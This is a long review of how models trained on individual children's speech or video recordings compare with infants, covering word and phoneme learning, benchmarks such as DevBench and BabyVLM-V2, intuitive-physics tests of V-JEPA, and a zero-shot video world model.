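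The dictionary stores the words that the decoder predicts reliably. It only records test results and isn't used in training. At the end of each simulated week, the researchers test the model on the following week's speech, which it has not yet trained on. Alignment software uses the transcript to mark where each word and sound begins and ends. A prediction counts as correct if the decoder's probabilities match the word for at least 90% of its duration, and a word counts as learned after 15 correct predictions.

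### A simulated childhood

These models trained on the speech in the order the family spoke it, one simulated day at a time, whereas most networks train on shuffled data. Training started at two months because the researchers reserved the first two months for learning to separate speech from background noise, which they did not model. The daily amount of speech rose from two hours in the early months to eight hours at 14 months, on the same schedule for all eight children.

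The recordings yielded 3 to 7.5 hours of usable speech a day, depending on the home, so in homes with less speech, one simulated day uses up more than one real day of recordings. The speech ran out after 14 to 20 simulated months for three of the children, and the other five had enough for about 30.

After one pass through each day's speech, the model replays speech from earlier days for at least 24 more rounds of the same length, sampling recent days more often. Raviv and colleagues modelled this replay on memory consolidation during sleep, citing evidence that infants generalise newly learned word meanings while they sleep.

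From 14 months, replaying an eight-hour day 24 times comes to 192 hours of speech. A child who sleeps 12 hours a night would have to replay it at 16 times normal speaking speed to fit it into one night's sleep.

### What the models learned

The preprint describes one child in detail, under the pseudonym Coral. The researchers first checked whether the speech units matched English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as /b/ and /p/. For each sound in the test speech, they found the unit that filled most of its duration. They then took all the sounds matched to each unit and calculated the unit's purity, the share of those sounds that were a single phoneme. If a unit was the main one in 100 sounds and 91 of them were /b/, its purity for /b/ was 0.91.

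After 24 simulated months, 38 of the 39 phonemes had at least one unit with a purity above 0.5, and the best units averaged 0.91. The exception was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in Coral's home for the model to learn. The model did most of this learning in the first eight months and had learned all 38 by about 15 months. The other seven models learned 36 to 38 phonemes at about the same ages.

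The researchers measured word learning with 649 items from the CDI checklist, leaving out phrases and names. Caregivers reported that Coral understood 97 of them at 12 months. The curve the researchers fitted to these reports reached 632 at 24 months, and by then Coral's model had also learned nearly all of the items. The model learned thousands of words, including those outside the checklist and counting forms such as "eat" and "ate" as one word.

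For each of the eight pairs, Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which child and model reached every 10% step of the checklist, from 10% to 90%. These ages differed by 22 days on average, ranging from 15 to 56 days across the children. The age at which a child knew half the checklist words varied from about 12 to 22 months, and each model reached that point at close to the same age as its child.

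One child, Beryl, did not fit the pattern. Caregivers reported that Beryl understood more than 150 words at eight months, an exceptionally high number, while the model reached 150 only at about 11 months. But caregivers may overestimate what a baby understands, so the mismatch is weak evidence against the model.

### How much of the match is built in

The researchers adjusted three settings separately for each child, and they chose all three with the help of that child's own vocabulary reports.

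| Setting | What it controls | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per hour of speech | How soon the encoder's units settle | From the age at which the child understood 50 words |
| Midpoint of the decoder's schedule | When the decoder starts to learn quickly | From the age at which the child understood half the CDI words |
| Rounds of exposure per day (25, 30, 35 or 40) | How often the model repeats speech | By the best match to the child's vocabulary curve |

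The first setting shows how the fitting works. Let S be the number of updates to the network's weights by the age at which the child understood 50 words. Then

S = H × X × U

where H is the hours of speech the child is assumed to have heard by that age, X is the number of rounds of exposure a day, and U is the number of updates per hour of speech. The encoder needs about 100,000 updates to settle, so Raviv and colleagues set S to that figure and solved for U. Suppose that one child understood 50 words after 500 hours of speech and another after 1,000 hours (invented figures), and that both models get 25 rounds a day. The first model then makes 8 updates per hour of speech and the second makes 4. The faster child gets the faster model by construction.

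This fitting affects the sounds as well as the words. The researchers chose settings that make the encoder settle at about the age when the child understands 50 words, which is partly why the models' phoneme learning matches the timetable known from infants.

The vocabulary match is even weaker evidence, because so little is left to predict. Raviv and colleagues describe each child's progress with an S-shaped curve that ends at 649 words and is defined by two numbers, the age at the midpoint and the steepness. With three adjustable settings, two of them tied to points on that curve, a close match at the midpoint is almost guaranteed. The steepness was harder to match. The models started learning words somewhat later than the children and then learned faster.

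Much of the children's curve is also extrapolated. Caregivers' reports of which words a child understood stop at 16 months. The figures for Coral imply a midpoint at about 16 months, so nearly all of the upper half of Coral's curve comes from the formula. The researchers also extrapolated the model's curve for the three children whose recordings ran out early. The 22-day figure is therefore partly the distance between two extrapolations.

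Raviv and colleagues interpret the three settings as differences between the children ("nature") that interact with differences in what each child heard ("nurture"). That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment can't test it, because the settings come from the outcome they are meant to explain. Differences in measured input can't explain much of the ten-month spread in the children's midpoints. Speech rates ranged from 2,670 to 3,806 words an hour, a factor of 1.4, and every child got the same number of hours at a given age. The spread must therefore come mainly from the settings.

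The preprint does not report either of two better tests. One would choose the settings using data from a child's first year and then predict the second year. The other would train every model with the same settings to see whether the input alone predicts who learns first.

The order in which the models learned nouns is better evidence, because the researchers did not fit it. It agreed strongly with the order in which the children learned them, though less so for the children with shorter recordings. Word frequency might explain this agreement. Both a child and a network probably learn frequent words before rare ones, so ranking the nouns by how often they occur in the home might give much the same order.

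The shape of the learning curve also needs cautious interpretation. Children learn few words in their first year and then speed up sharply. Frank and colleagues found no such acceleration in their models of word–picture matching on BabyView. With little data, the models did better than one-year-olds, but they then improved more slowly than children do. The models trained on the First 1,000 Days speech do accelerate, but they don't explain why children speed up, because the training schedule holds back the decoder's learning early on and raises it around the child's own midpoint.

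### Clean speech and a lenient test

The models trained on synthetic speech rather than the recordings themselves, because microphones around a room pick up echoes, kitchen noise and people talking over each other. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings with software and used a speech synthesiser to produce clean audio from the transcripts. They joined sentences into segments of about 34 words and used eight adult female voices per home. A copy of the mother's voice spoke 30% of the segments, and the other seven shared the rest equally. The researchers then transcribed the synthetic audio and redid segments that differed too much from the original text.

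Transcribing the recordings and synthesising speech from the transcripts removes much of what makes the infant's task hard. A half-audible remark from across the room becomes as clear as a sentence spoken to the child, if the software transcribed it. Fathers and siblings all speak in women's voices, and a synthesiser probably pronounces "ball" more consistently than a family does. Transcription errors remain, but they are spoken clearly too. The synthesiser and the transcription software also learned from far more speech than any child hears, so outside data made each model's task easier, even though the model started with no knowledge of language.

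The synthetic speech also makes the task harder in one way, because the procedure discards each family's intonation. Overall, it probably still makes the task easier, and the researchers list the clean audio first among the study's limitations.

The tests are also more lenient than they appear from the headline numbers. A phoneme counts as learned if units with a purity of at least 0.5 cover 30% of its occurrences, so most of its occurrences may fall on units shared with other sounds. There are 512 units for 39 phonemes, or about 13 each, which makes it easier for some units to be pure.

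The model trains on continuous sound, but the scoring procedure for words begins a new segment wherever the transcript marks the start of a word. The test therefore does not show that the model could find word beginnings by itself, as an infant must.

Within a word, a segment breaks only if the decoder's smoothed probability falls below 0.05, or if it drops by more than 0.3 from its peak to a value below 0.6. A word whose units all had a probability of 0.1 would pass. That probability does reflect learning, since an even guess over 512 units would give each about 0.002, but it is hardly the high confidence that the preprint describes. The 15 correct predictions also add up over the whole run, with no penalty for failures. If a word occurs 5,000 times in the test speech, the model can miss it 4,985 times and still count as having learned it. Raviv and colleagues varied these thresholds and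 report that the model's curve for Coral stayed close to the child's, but that may again reflect the fitted timing.

More fundamentally, the model learns only what words sound like, because it has no pictures or other information about what "ball" refers to. The CDI reports instead list the words that a caregiver thinks the child understands. Infants recognise the sound of their own name before they are five months old, long before they understand 50 words. If researchers compared the model's ability to predict sound patterns with a child's ability to recognise them, the child would probably be months ahead. The model had also learned thousands of words by 24 months, whereas two-year-olds understand several hundred, so its test seems to be much easier to pass than understanding a word.

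### The journal version

The *Science* article appears to keep the preprint's main findings. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes the same eight separate models and 20-millisecond slices. It reports that the models needed about one simulated year to learn the sounds of English and then built up vocabularies of several thousand words. It also reports that models trained on only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and that models without replay struggled.

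Her account differs from the preprint in two ways, perhaps to simplify for a general audience. She describes the training material as audio recordings, without mentioning synthetic speech, and says replay goes over that day's material, whereas the preprint's replay draws on earlier days. She also says the group plans to include gestures and facial expressions in later models.

Independent assessments are scarce so far. The N + 1 article quotes no outside researcher. Sciety, a website that collects reviews of preprints, showed no reviews or comments for the preprint, which it listed under a different title, *The First 1000 Days*.

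### How much speech and repetition the models needed

Raviv and colleagues retrained Coral's model on fractions of each day's speech. With 10%, just under an hour a day, it learned none of the 649 words in the CDI, a list of words young children commonly know, by 24 months. With 30%, about 2.6 hours a day, it learned 80. With 70%, it learned about 90% as many as with all the data. The model's wider vocabulary shrank more. With half the speech, or up to four hours a day, it learned only 19% as many words as with the full amount. Most words outside the CDI are rare, and a rare word that loses half its occurrences may no longer be repeated often enough to be learned.

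Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, so the model given a tenth of that was trained on about a million. Frank estimates that a home with little talk supplies 100,000 words a month, or 1.2 million a year. Children in such homes still learn words in their first two years, but the model learned none of the checklist words from nearly as much speech. Even with clean audio, heavy replay and a lenient test, it seems to need considerably more speech than a child does.

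The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage because the researchers chose its settings for the full amount of speech. At a fixed update rate, a model that gets a tenth of the speech makes a tenth of the updates, and the encoder alone needs about 100,000 updates to settle. Unless the researchers compensated for this, some of the collapse at 10% and 30% of the speech comes from too little training rather than too few words. A model with settings chosen for a home with little speech might do better.

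The same doubt applies to the claim that the model needed the full recordings to match Coral's progress. Its settings were chosen to match her curve with all the data, so training it on less was bound to leave it behind her.

Replay affected learning as much as the recordings did. Coral's model did not learn effectively from one exposure to each day's speech, and it still struggled with up to five. About 25 to 30 exposures were enough, and more added little. Jiang and colleagues also found that CVCL learned almost nothing from a single chronological pass and that replay recovered part of the lost performance, so two quite different learners needed repetition.

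It is less clear that going back to earlier days causes the improvement. Cutting 25 rounds to one also cuts the number of updates by a factor of 25, unless the updates become more frequent. In a separate test, Raviv and colleagues found that more updates per hour of speech made the model learn half the CDI list sooner. Some of replay's benefit may therefore come from more training. Repeating only the current day's speech 25 times would help separate the two effects.

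### Why 61 hours can be enough for a different task

The model learned no checklist words from a tenth of Coral's speech over two simulated years, or roughly 400 hours. Vong and colleagues reported that CVCL learned to match dozens of words to pictures from 61 hours of video. These results are compatible because the two models had different tasks.

CVCL received typed words. Every "ball" in its 37,500 utterances was the same symbol, so it could immediately start linking the word to pictures. Coral's model had to build its own sound units first, then learn that a certain sequence of them recurs, even though eight speakers pronounce it differently and the surrounding words change how it begins and ends. The model uses most of its speech data to learn these things, work that CVCL's transcribers had already done.

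The tests also differ. CVCL had to pick one picture out of four, so a weak link between a word and a kind of scene was enough to beat the 25% expected by chance. Coral's model had to predict nearly the whole sound of a word, 15 times over, and many of its words were less common than CVCL's best ones. A word-picture learner can also learn a lot from the roughly one in ten utterances that refer to something in view, as Frank and colleagues found. A model learning to predict speech has no such shortcut, because every utterance is equally part of its task.

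The difference shrinks further when repetition is counted. CVCL made up to 400 passes through its data, or about 24,000 hours of video. Coral's model, with a tenth of its speech and 25 rounds a day, processed about 10,000 hours of audio. By this rough measure, CVCL may have done more than twice as much processing, though it had far less distinct data.

A child learns to pick out words in speech and to link them to what she sees at the same time, and each may make the other easier. Seeing a ball whenever she hears a certain string of sounds could help her notice that the string is a word. Neither model can show whether this happens, because CVCL gets no sound and Coral's model gets no pictures. Raviv and colleagues name audiovisual learning as a next step, and their recordings include video of the rooms as well as speech. But their cameras were fixed, so they didn't capture the child's own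 view, which CVCL relied on.

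## How the models compare with infants and toddlers on the same kinds of test

Raviv and colleagues used different standards for knowing a word in their model and in children, and many claims that a model matches a toddler depend on a similar mismatch. A sound comparison gives both learners the same items and scores them the same way, but only a few studies have done that. This is difficult partly because babies cannot answer questions, so researchers infer what they know from where they look or what their parents report.

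### What each infant test measures

In the looking-while-listening task, a child sees two pictures side by side, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball!" while a camera records the child's eyes. Accuracy is the share of looking time spent on the ball in the few seconds after the word begins. Reaction time is how long the child takes to switch from the shoe to the ball, so it can be measured only on trials where the child was looking at the shoe when the word began. According to *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures*, researchers conclude that children understand a word if they look at the named picture significantly more than chance predicts.

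The percentages for models and toddlers measure different things. A model that picks the ball on 60% of trials gets the other 40% wrong. A toddler's 60% is the share of time spent looking at the ball, and the remaining 40% isn't an error rate, because even a child who knows the word well will glance at the shoe.

Parents can fill in the CDI vocabulary checklist, which covers hundreds of words, without visiting a laboratory. It shows how many words a child knows and, if parents fill it in repeatedly, the order in which the child learns them. The form for children up to 18 months asks about words the child understands, while the form for 16 to 30 months asks only about words the child says. *Gazing Into Language Development* describes the checklist as reliable between 8 and 30 months, but cautions that it may miss differences between infants who do not talk yet. Comparing a model's vocabulary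 with a CDI total also requires deciding how well the model must do on a word to count as knowing it. That choice affects the total more than it affects the order of learning.

Violation-of-expectation experiments test what infants know about physical events. An infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. Looking longer at the impossible scene suggests the infant expected something else. Infants may also look longer at whatever is new or eye-catching, so researchers first show them similar scenes until their interest fades. The method shows whether infants can tell two events apart, but not how they do it.

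### Familiar words from six months to five years

Bergelson and Swingley reported in 2012 that infants begin to recognise common nouns at six to nine months. At ten waking hours a day, a six-month-old has had about 1,800 hours of experience, about 30 times as much as CVCL's 61 hours of video.

That early knowledge is fragile and improves for years. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 looking-while-listening datasets from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to five years. Older children looked at the named picture faster and more accurately, and their performance varied less from trial to trial. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of age, so children improve about as much between one and two years as between two and four. Many skills learned through practice follow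 a similar curve.

Among children of the same age, those with larger vocabularies, as reported by their parents, also tended to recognize words more accurately (a correlation of 0.45). Children who recognized words quickly at their first session went on to learn words faster, but Frank and colleagues found no sign that children whose speed improved more also gained more words. It is unclear from these data which causes which. Most of the children also came from well-educated families near universities.

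These curves complicate the claim that a model recognises words "like a two-year-old". The experiments used words that children of the tested age usually know, yet the children's performance on them kept changing, so a child's knowledge of "ball" is a matter of degree. A model such as CVCL gives its answer in one step and has no reaction time, so researchers can compare its accuracy with a child's but not its speed, although the pooled data link children's speed to later vocabulary.

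Children also don't need much speech addressed to them to reach this stage. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024) reports that these infants' odds of looking at the named picture were 1.28 times as high after the word as before it, and that the effect grew with age. CVCL, by contrast, was trained only on utterances that adults addressed to child S.

### New words after a few hearings

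In laboratory studies since the 1970s, young children have also linked a new word to a new object after hearing it about ten times or fewer, and sometimes only once. But two-year-olds often forget the word within minutes if they have had only one chance to link it to the object.

No one appears to have given a single-child model a test of this kind. The MEWL benchmark tests whether a model can work out a new word's meaning from a handful of scenes. But *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) points out that MEWL includes data only from adults, who did so poorly on some parts that children would probably struggle too. The networks that Vong and Lake tested on laboratory word learning in 2022 matched people after a single pass, but they had not been trained on a child's recordings.

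The evidence suggests that single-child models would do badly at learning words from only a few exposures. Even a rare word such as "kayak" may have come up 1,200 times over CVCL's repeated passes through its training data. When Jiang and colleagues gave CVCL a single pass, it scored barely above chance.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could pair a new word with a new object five times, updating a trained single-child model after each pairing, and then test the model on a different example of the object. The test would also need to cover the model's old words, because networks often lose earlier learning when they train on a few new examples.

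### DevBench: the same pictures for children and models

DevBench is the closest thing to a direct comparison for word knowledge. It has seven tasks, each with answers from people, and five of them include children. To get round the difference between looking time and correct answers, Tan and colleagues compare how children and models spread their choices over the pictures:

D = min over β of (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ hₜᵢ log(hₜᵢ / pₜᵢ), with pₜᵢ = exp(β mₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β mₜⱼ)

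Here T is the number of trials, hₜᵢ is the share of children's looking or choices that went to picture i on trial t, and mₜᵢ is the model's score for how well that picture matches the word. The researchers pick the scaling number β that gives each model its best fit. A D of 0 means that model and children behave identically. In an invented example, children look at the dog 70% of the time and the cat 30%. A model that splits 65 to 35 gets a D of about 0.006, and one that splits evenly gets 0.082.

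| Task | Who took it | CVCL | CLIP, large version | Untrained network | One half of the people against the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening, two pictures (lower is better) | 294 children, about 1½ to 2½ years | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.087 | 0.010 |
| Picture vocabulary, four pictures (lower is better) | 1,575 children aged 3 to 12, and 205 adults | 0.740 | 0.179 | 0.740 | 0.091 |
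| Sorting objects by kind (higher is better) | 73 infants, 4 to 19 months | 0.138 | 0.005 | 0.246 | 0.251 |

On looking while listening, CVCL is on average closer to an untrained network than to the children, and it resembled only the youngest group, aged about 18 months. For that group its D was 0.005, nearly as good as CLIP's 0.002 and far better than the 0.059 of models that answered at chance. For the two older groups, both about two and a half on average, its D was 0.027 and 0.147, compared with 0.030 and 0.174 at chance. Each group saw different pictures, so the words may explain part of this difference, and some DevBench tasks have few items.

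The picture vocabulary task is too hard to be a fair test of CVCL. Its words include "swordfish" and "typewriter", and its youngest participants were three years old, older than child S was when the recordings ended.

The third task measures which pairs of pictures infants treat as different, then whether a model groups the pictures in a similar way. The untrained network, whose weights are random, scored 0.246, almost as high as one half of the infants scored when compared with the other half. CVCL scored 0.138. The task therefore cannot show that training on a child's video made CVCL more infant-like, although Tan and colleagues conclude from CVCL's lead over the other trained models that its visual representation is closer to an infant's.

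Tan and colleagues note in DevBench that two tests from earlier sections, the Zorro grammar test and the white-background photographs for CVCL, came with no data from children. The researchers who used those tests assumed that young children would do well. That is plausible for "ball", but nobody knows what a two-year-old would score on all 64 categories of photographs or on Zorro's sentences.

### Ten tasks from a children's assessment

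A much broader set of tests has the same gap. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, an assessment of children's development that a team funded by the US National Institutes of Health released in February 2025. The original uses cartoon drawings and has only a couple of items for most skills. The adapted version has thousands of items per task and uses pictures taken from SAYCam videos.

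The researchers trained a model from scratch on the recordings of all three SAYCam children. They matched speech to video and kept the 138 of 478 hours in which other AI models rated the words as at least loosely fitting the picture. The model has an image network of 300 million parameters and a language network of 1.1 billion. They then fine-tuned it on 113,000 worked examples from eight of the ten tasks. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

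| Task | Guessing | BabyVLM-V2 | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the named picture out of four | 25.0 | 32.4 | 95.0 | 91.8 |
| Finding a named object in a scene | 25.0 | 37.8 | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| Counting up to 12 objects | 8.3 | 47.3 | 69.1 | 99.1 |
| Remembering which picture is new | 25.0 | 90.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| Matching objects by orientation | 33.3 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Choosing the picture with more, artificial scenes | 50.0 | 99.7 | 88.9 | 98.2 |
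| Overall | 31.8 | 63.9 | 87.6 | 93.0 |

The model beat adults at matching orientation and judging which picture has more. But the researchers gave it between 11,000 and 12,500 practice examples of each task, whereas a child in a clinic gets an instruction and perhaps a demonstration. The model's scores therefore mostly show what a network can learn from many labelled examples. On the two tasks that depend on word meanings, it scored close to chance even with practice.

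The model scored close to chance on the two tasks left out of its fine-tuning, which give a better idea of what it learned from the recordings. These were looking while listening, which the Toolbox uses from six months of age, and subitizing, which means seeing at a glance how many objects there are. The model also did worse on a version of the battery with pictures from adults' head cameras, scoring 41.1% against 55.2% in the same comparison on SAYCam pictures.

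Replacing the parents' words with accurate captions written by GPT-4o raised the overall score only from 63.9% to 65.4%, and the picture-vocabulary score from 32.4% to 34.3%. This adds to the evidence that poor matches between speech and video are not the only obstacle, although the researchers had already filtered out the worst-matched pairs.

There are no published scores for children on the adapted tasks. The team has begun to survey children through an online research platform and expects this to take a couple of years. Until then, the human scores come from adults, and the claim that the tasks suit a toddler's abilities rests on the ages for which the original Toolbox was designed. Those ages are a reasonable guide to difficulty, but they don't show whether 63.9% is above or below a typical three-year-old's score.

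### Measuring surprise in a video model

For physical events, researchers replace an infant's looking time with a model's prediction error, which they call surprise. The model that most of these studies use is V-JEPA, from Meta. During training, an encoder network converts the visible parts of a video into features, and a predictor network tries to predict the features of the hidden parts. The model therefore never has to predict exact pixels. For a test, researchers show it some frames, let it predict the features of the next ones, and compare the prediction with what happens:

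Sₜ = ‖ p(f(Vₜ … Vₜ₊C)) − g(Vₜ … Vₜ₊C₊M) ‖₁

Here f encodes the C frames of context starting at time t, p predicts the features of the following M frames, and g gives the actual features of those frames. The double bars mean the sum of the sizes of all the differences. Sₜ is then averaged over the whole video. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average, however small the margin, so 0.42 for the possible video and 0.43 for the impossible one (invented figures) counts as correct. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. Researchers try several context lengths and keep the best, which slightly inflates every model's accuracy.

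In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used this method to test a V-JEPA model trained on about 15 years of online video, mostly tutorials. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks. It did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but a similar model was only about as accurate as an untrained network on solidity and collisions.

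Garrido and colleagues then cut the training data to 128 hours of distinct tutorial video, less than SAYCam has from any one child, and the model still got more than 70% of IntPhys pairs right on every property. However, they kept total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model trained on each hour about 2,000 times. They suggested trying video that resembles what infants see.

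### The SAYCam experiment

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA with 215 million parameters on 472 hours of video from the three SAYCam children. They tested it on 506 pairs of videos from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a newer benchmark with photorealistic scenes that include moving shadows, objects that block the view, and sometimes a moving camera. The pairs test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and stay solid.

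| Model and training video | Distinct hours | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, SAYCam | 472 | – | 50% |
| Masked autoencoder, SAYCam | A few hundred | – | 53% |
| V-JEPA, tutorials | 128 | Over 70% | 54% |
| V-JEPA, online video | About 130,000 | 98% | – |
| V-JEPA 2, online video | 1.73 million | – | 52% |
| Adults | – | – | 96% |

The SAYCam model did no better than guessing. With 506 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about two points either way, so the differences between the four models on IntPhys 2 mean little. Su and colleagues also plotted surprise frame by frame. The curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, so noise can easily change the result for any one pair.

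Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for current designs to learn intuitive physics. The V-JEPA 2 result supports this more than the SAYCam result does, because V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.73 million hours of video, about 3,700 times as much, and still scored near chance. But when every model fails, the test cannot show whether a child's video is better or worse training data than tutorials. The 128-hour model shows this most clearly, since the same network scored over 70% on IntPhys but 54% on IntPhys 2. Su and colleagues report no score on the original IntPhys for their SAYCam model, so the models cannot yet be compared on simpler scenes. They also trained it for 12,000 steps, a fifth of the usual 60,000, to suit the smaller dataset.

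The gap to human performance is similarly hard to interpret, because the 96% on IntPhys 2 comes from adults. Infants under a year old reliably expect objects to persist and to move along continuous paths, but they showed this in plain, staged scenes closer to the original IntPhys. They would probably notice some of the violations in IntPhys 2, but its moving cameras and cluttered scenes could confuse them too.

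### Do high surprise scores show physical understanding?

Even V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys may overstate what it learned. An object that jumps from one place to another breaks a law of physics but also produces an unusual pattern of motion on the screen, and a model could respond to the pattern alone. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated these two explanations by flipping videos left to right, turning them upside down or playing them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of motion, but only the left–right flip leaves the physics intact, because the other two make a falling object rise.

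On GRASP, where V-JEPA had scored 66%, the model's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for left-right flips, as expected if it had learned about gravity and momentum. The pattern was the opposite on IntPhys, so that benchmark gives weaker evidence that V-JEPA learned physics, even though the model scored best on it. Infant researchers face the same kind of problem, but they reduce it with repeated showings before the test, a step that the standard test for models lacks.

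Large video generators did no better in a different kind of test from November 2026. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical starting pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just inside or just past the point where it would tip off a table. Each model had to generate a video of what happened next for each picture, and it passed a pair only if both videos ended correctly. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3%, because the generators usually produced the same outcome for both pictures. Its score rose to 73.7% when the prompt stated the right outcome, so most of the failure came from predicting what would happen rather than drawing it.

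The pictures contained the needed information, since a model that reads images and answers in text passed 87.3% of the pairs built from real scenes, while the best video generator passed 31.3%. The image-reading model was trained on a great deal of text as well as images, which fits the idea that video prediction alone is a poor way to learn what decides an outcome. However, the test does not measure surprise, and V-JEPA was not among the 11 models. Infants a few months old look longer when a badly supported box fails to fall, but they have not taken this test, and its differences of a few millimetres may be too fine for them.

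Su and colleagues suspect that the model falls short because it cannot act. A child turns her head, reaches and drops things, and sees what follows, while SAYCam gives a model only the resulting pictures. Motamed (2026) argues more generally, in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, that a system that only watches struggles to tell causes from coincidences because it never sees the effects of its own interventions. BabyView's record of head motion would let researchers test part of this idea. But infants expect a poorly supported box to fall before they have handled many objects, so practice with objects is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An easier first step would be to test the SAYCam model on simpler scenes, such as the original IntPhys or the hand-and-object benchmark in the next section, and see whether it still scores at chance.

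## A video predictor trained on 132 hours from one child

After training on the SAYCam videos, V-JEPA did no better than guessing on tests of physical events. A different kind of video predictor, the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), has done much better with similar footage. Aw and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in April 2026. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene would change, for example if someone pushed an object. ZWM learns by predicting one video frame from another. The researchers then use its predictions to answer questions about motion, depth, objects and simple physical events, without giving it any labelled examples.

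Earlier vision models trained on children's video, such as the one Orhan and colleagues trained on clips of child S, needed labelled examples before anyone could test them. *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that using labels this way limits how strong such studies' claims can be.

### One whole frame and a tenth of the next

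Each training example is a pair of frames from the same video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. Both are 256 pixels square and cut into 1,024 small patches. The network, a vision transformer, receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second frame's patches, about 102 of them. It has to predict the pixels of the rest:

loss = average of ‖ f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m₂) ‖² over all pairs of frames

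Here f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m₂ is the set of revealed patches from the second frame, and Ψ is the network. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between predicted and real pixel values.

Suppose a child slides a red cup along a table between the two frames. The revealed patches are too few to show what the cup looks like, so the network has to take its colour and shape from the first frame and use the patches to work out where it went. One patch showing the rim 20 pixels further right is nearly enough to place the whole cup, if the network has learned that the parts of a cup move together. If patches from the wall and the table have shifted by the same amount as the cup, the child's head has turned. The training task therefore rewards a network for representing appearance separately from motion.

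Aw and colleagues measured how much seeing a few patches of a frame improves the network's prediction of the rest. They took 100 clips from Kinetics, set aside a fifth of each clip's second frame for scoring, and revealed increasing numbers of the remaining patches. Revealing 1% of the frame, about ten patches, cut the prediction error by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by 90%. Because so few patches determine the prediction, changing a single patch can change the whole predicted frame, and the readout depends on this sensitivity.

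The method builds in fewer human decisions than DINO because its only image augmentation is cropping both frames to the same random square. Showing one frame whole and hiding most of the other is still an inductive bias, because it suits a world where things keep their appearance as they move.

The main version, BabyZWM, was trained on 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, including about 100 hours from three- to five-year-olds at a preschool. Training used 102 million pairs of frames from a dataset of about 94 million frames, so each frame began a pair roughly once. ZWM comes in two sizes, with 170 million and one billion parameters.

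### Perturb, compare, aggregate

A trained ZWM can only fill in a missing frame. To answer a question with it, the researchers change its input slightly (perturb), see how the prediction changes (compare), and reduce the difference to an answer (aggregate).

The simplest question is where a point in one frame went in the next, which is called optical flow. To follow a point on the cup, the researchers paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. They run the network twice with the same revealed patches, once with the dot and once without:

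Δ = Ψ(f₁ with dot, m₂) − Ψ(f₁, m₂)

The two predictions are almost identical except where the network has drawn the dot in the second frame. The point's new position is where Δ is largest.

ZWM does object segmentation, which means finding which pixels belong to one object, from a single still picture. In a picture of a cup and a spoon on a table, for example, it would separate the cup's pixels from the spoon's.

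1. **Perturb.** The picture serves as the first frame. For the second frame, the researchers reveal one patch of the cup, moved 30 pixels to the right, and the corners of the picture, unchanged. The network predicts everything else. If it has learned that cups move as a whole, it predicts the entire cup 30 pixels further right, with the spoon and table where they were.
2. **Compare.** The white-dot method gives the optical flow between the original picture and the predicted one. It is about 30 pixels on the cup and about zero elsewhere.
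3. **Aggregate.** The pixels whose flow exceeds a threshold form the object. The researchers repeat this for eight directions, with shifts of 25 to 35 pixels, and combine the results.

The network can infer from the unchanged corners that the camera is still. Without them, it could interpret the moved patch as a turn of the child's head and shift the whole scene. Aw and colleagues argue that people also have this information, because the brain can use signals from the inner ear and its own commands to the muscles to detect whether the head is moving.

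To estimate depth, ZWM needs two pictures taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras. Nearby things shift more between the pictures than distant ones. The left picture serves as the first frame and the right as the second, and whichever of two points has less measured flow counts as the more distant one.

ZWM gets no training or examples for these tasks, but it does get a procedure for each one, which Aw and colleagues compare to the instructions in a prompt to a language model. Unlike a linear probe, these procedures need no labels, but whoever wrote them had to know that near things shift more between two views and that fixed corners indicate a still camera. The next section considers whether evolution could have supplied such procedures to infants.

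### Motion, depth and objects

The tests came from computer vision research, and none used children's footage. The flow test has 38,881 points in real videos, and the score is the share of points that a model places within a set distance of where people marked them. In the depth test, the model judges which of two points is further away in street scenes from KITTI, a collection filmed from a car, so guessing gives 50%. The segmentation test has 547 pictures. Its score is the number of pixels in both the model's region and the correct one, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the model marks 900 pixels, the correct region has 1,000 and they share 800, the score is 800/1,100, or 73%.

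| Model | Training data | Optical flow | Depth | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM, 170 million parameters | BabyView, 868 hours | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 |
| BabyZWM, 1 billion parameters | BabyView, 868 hours | 65.0 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| DINOv3 | BabyView, 868 hours | 34.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
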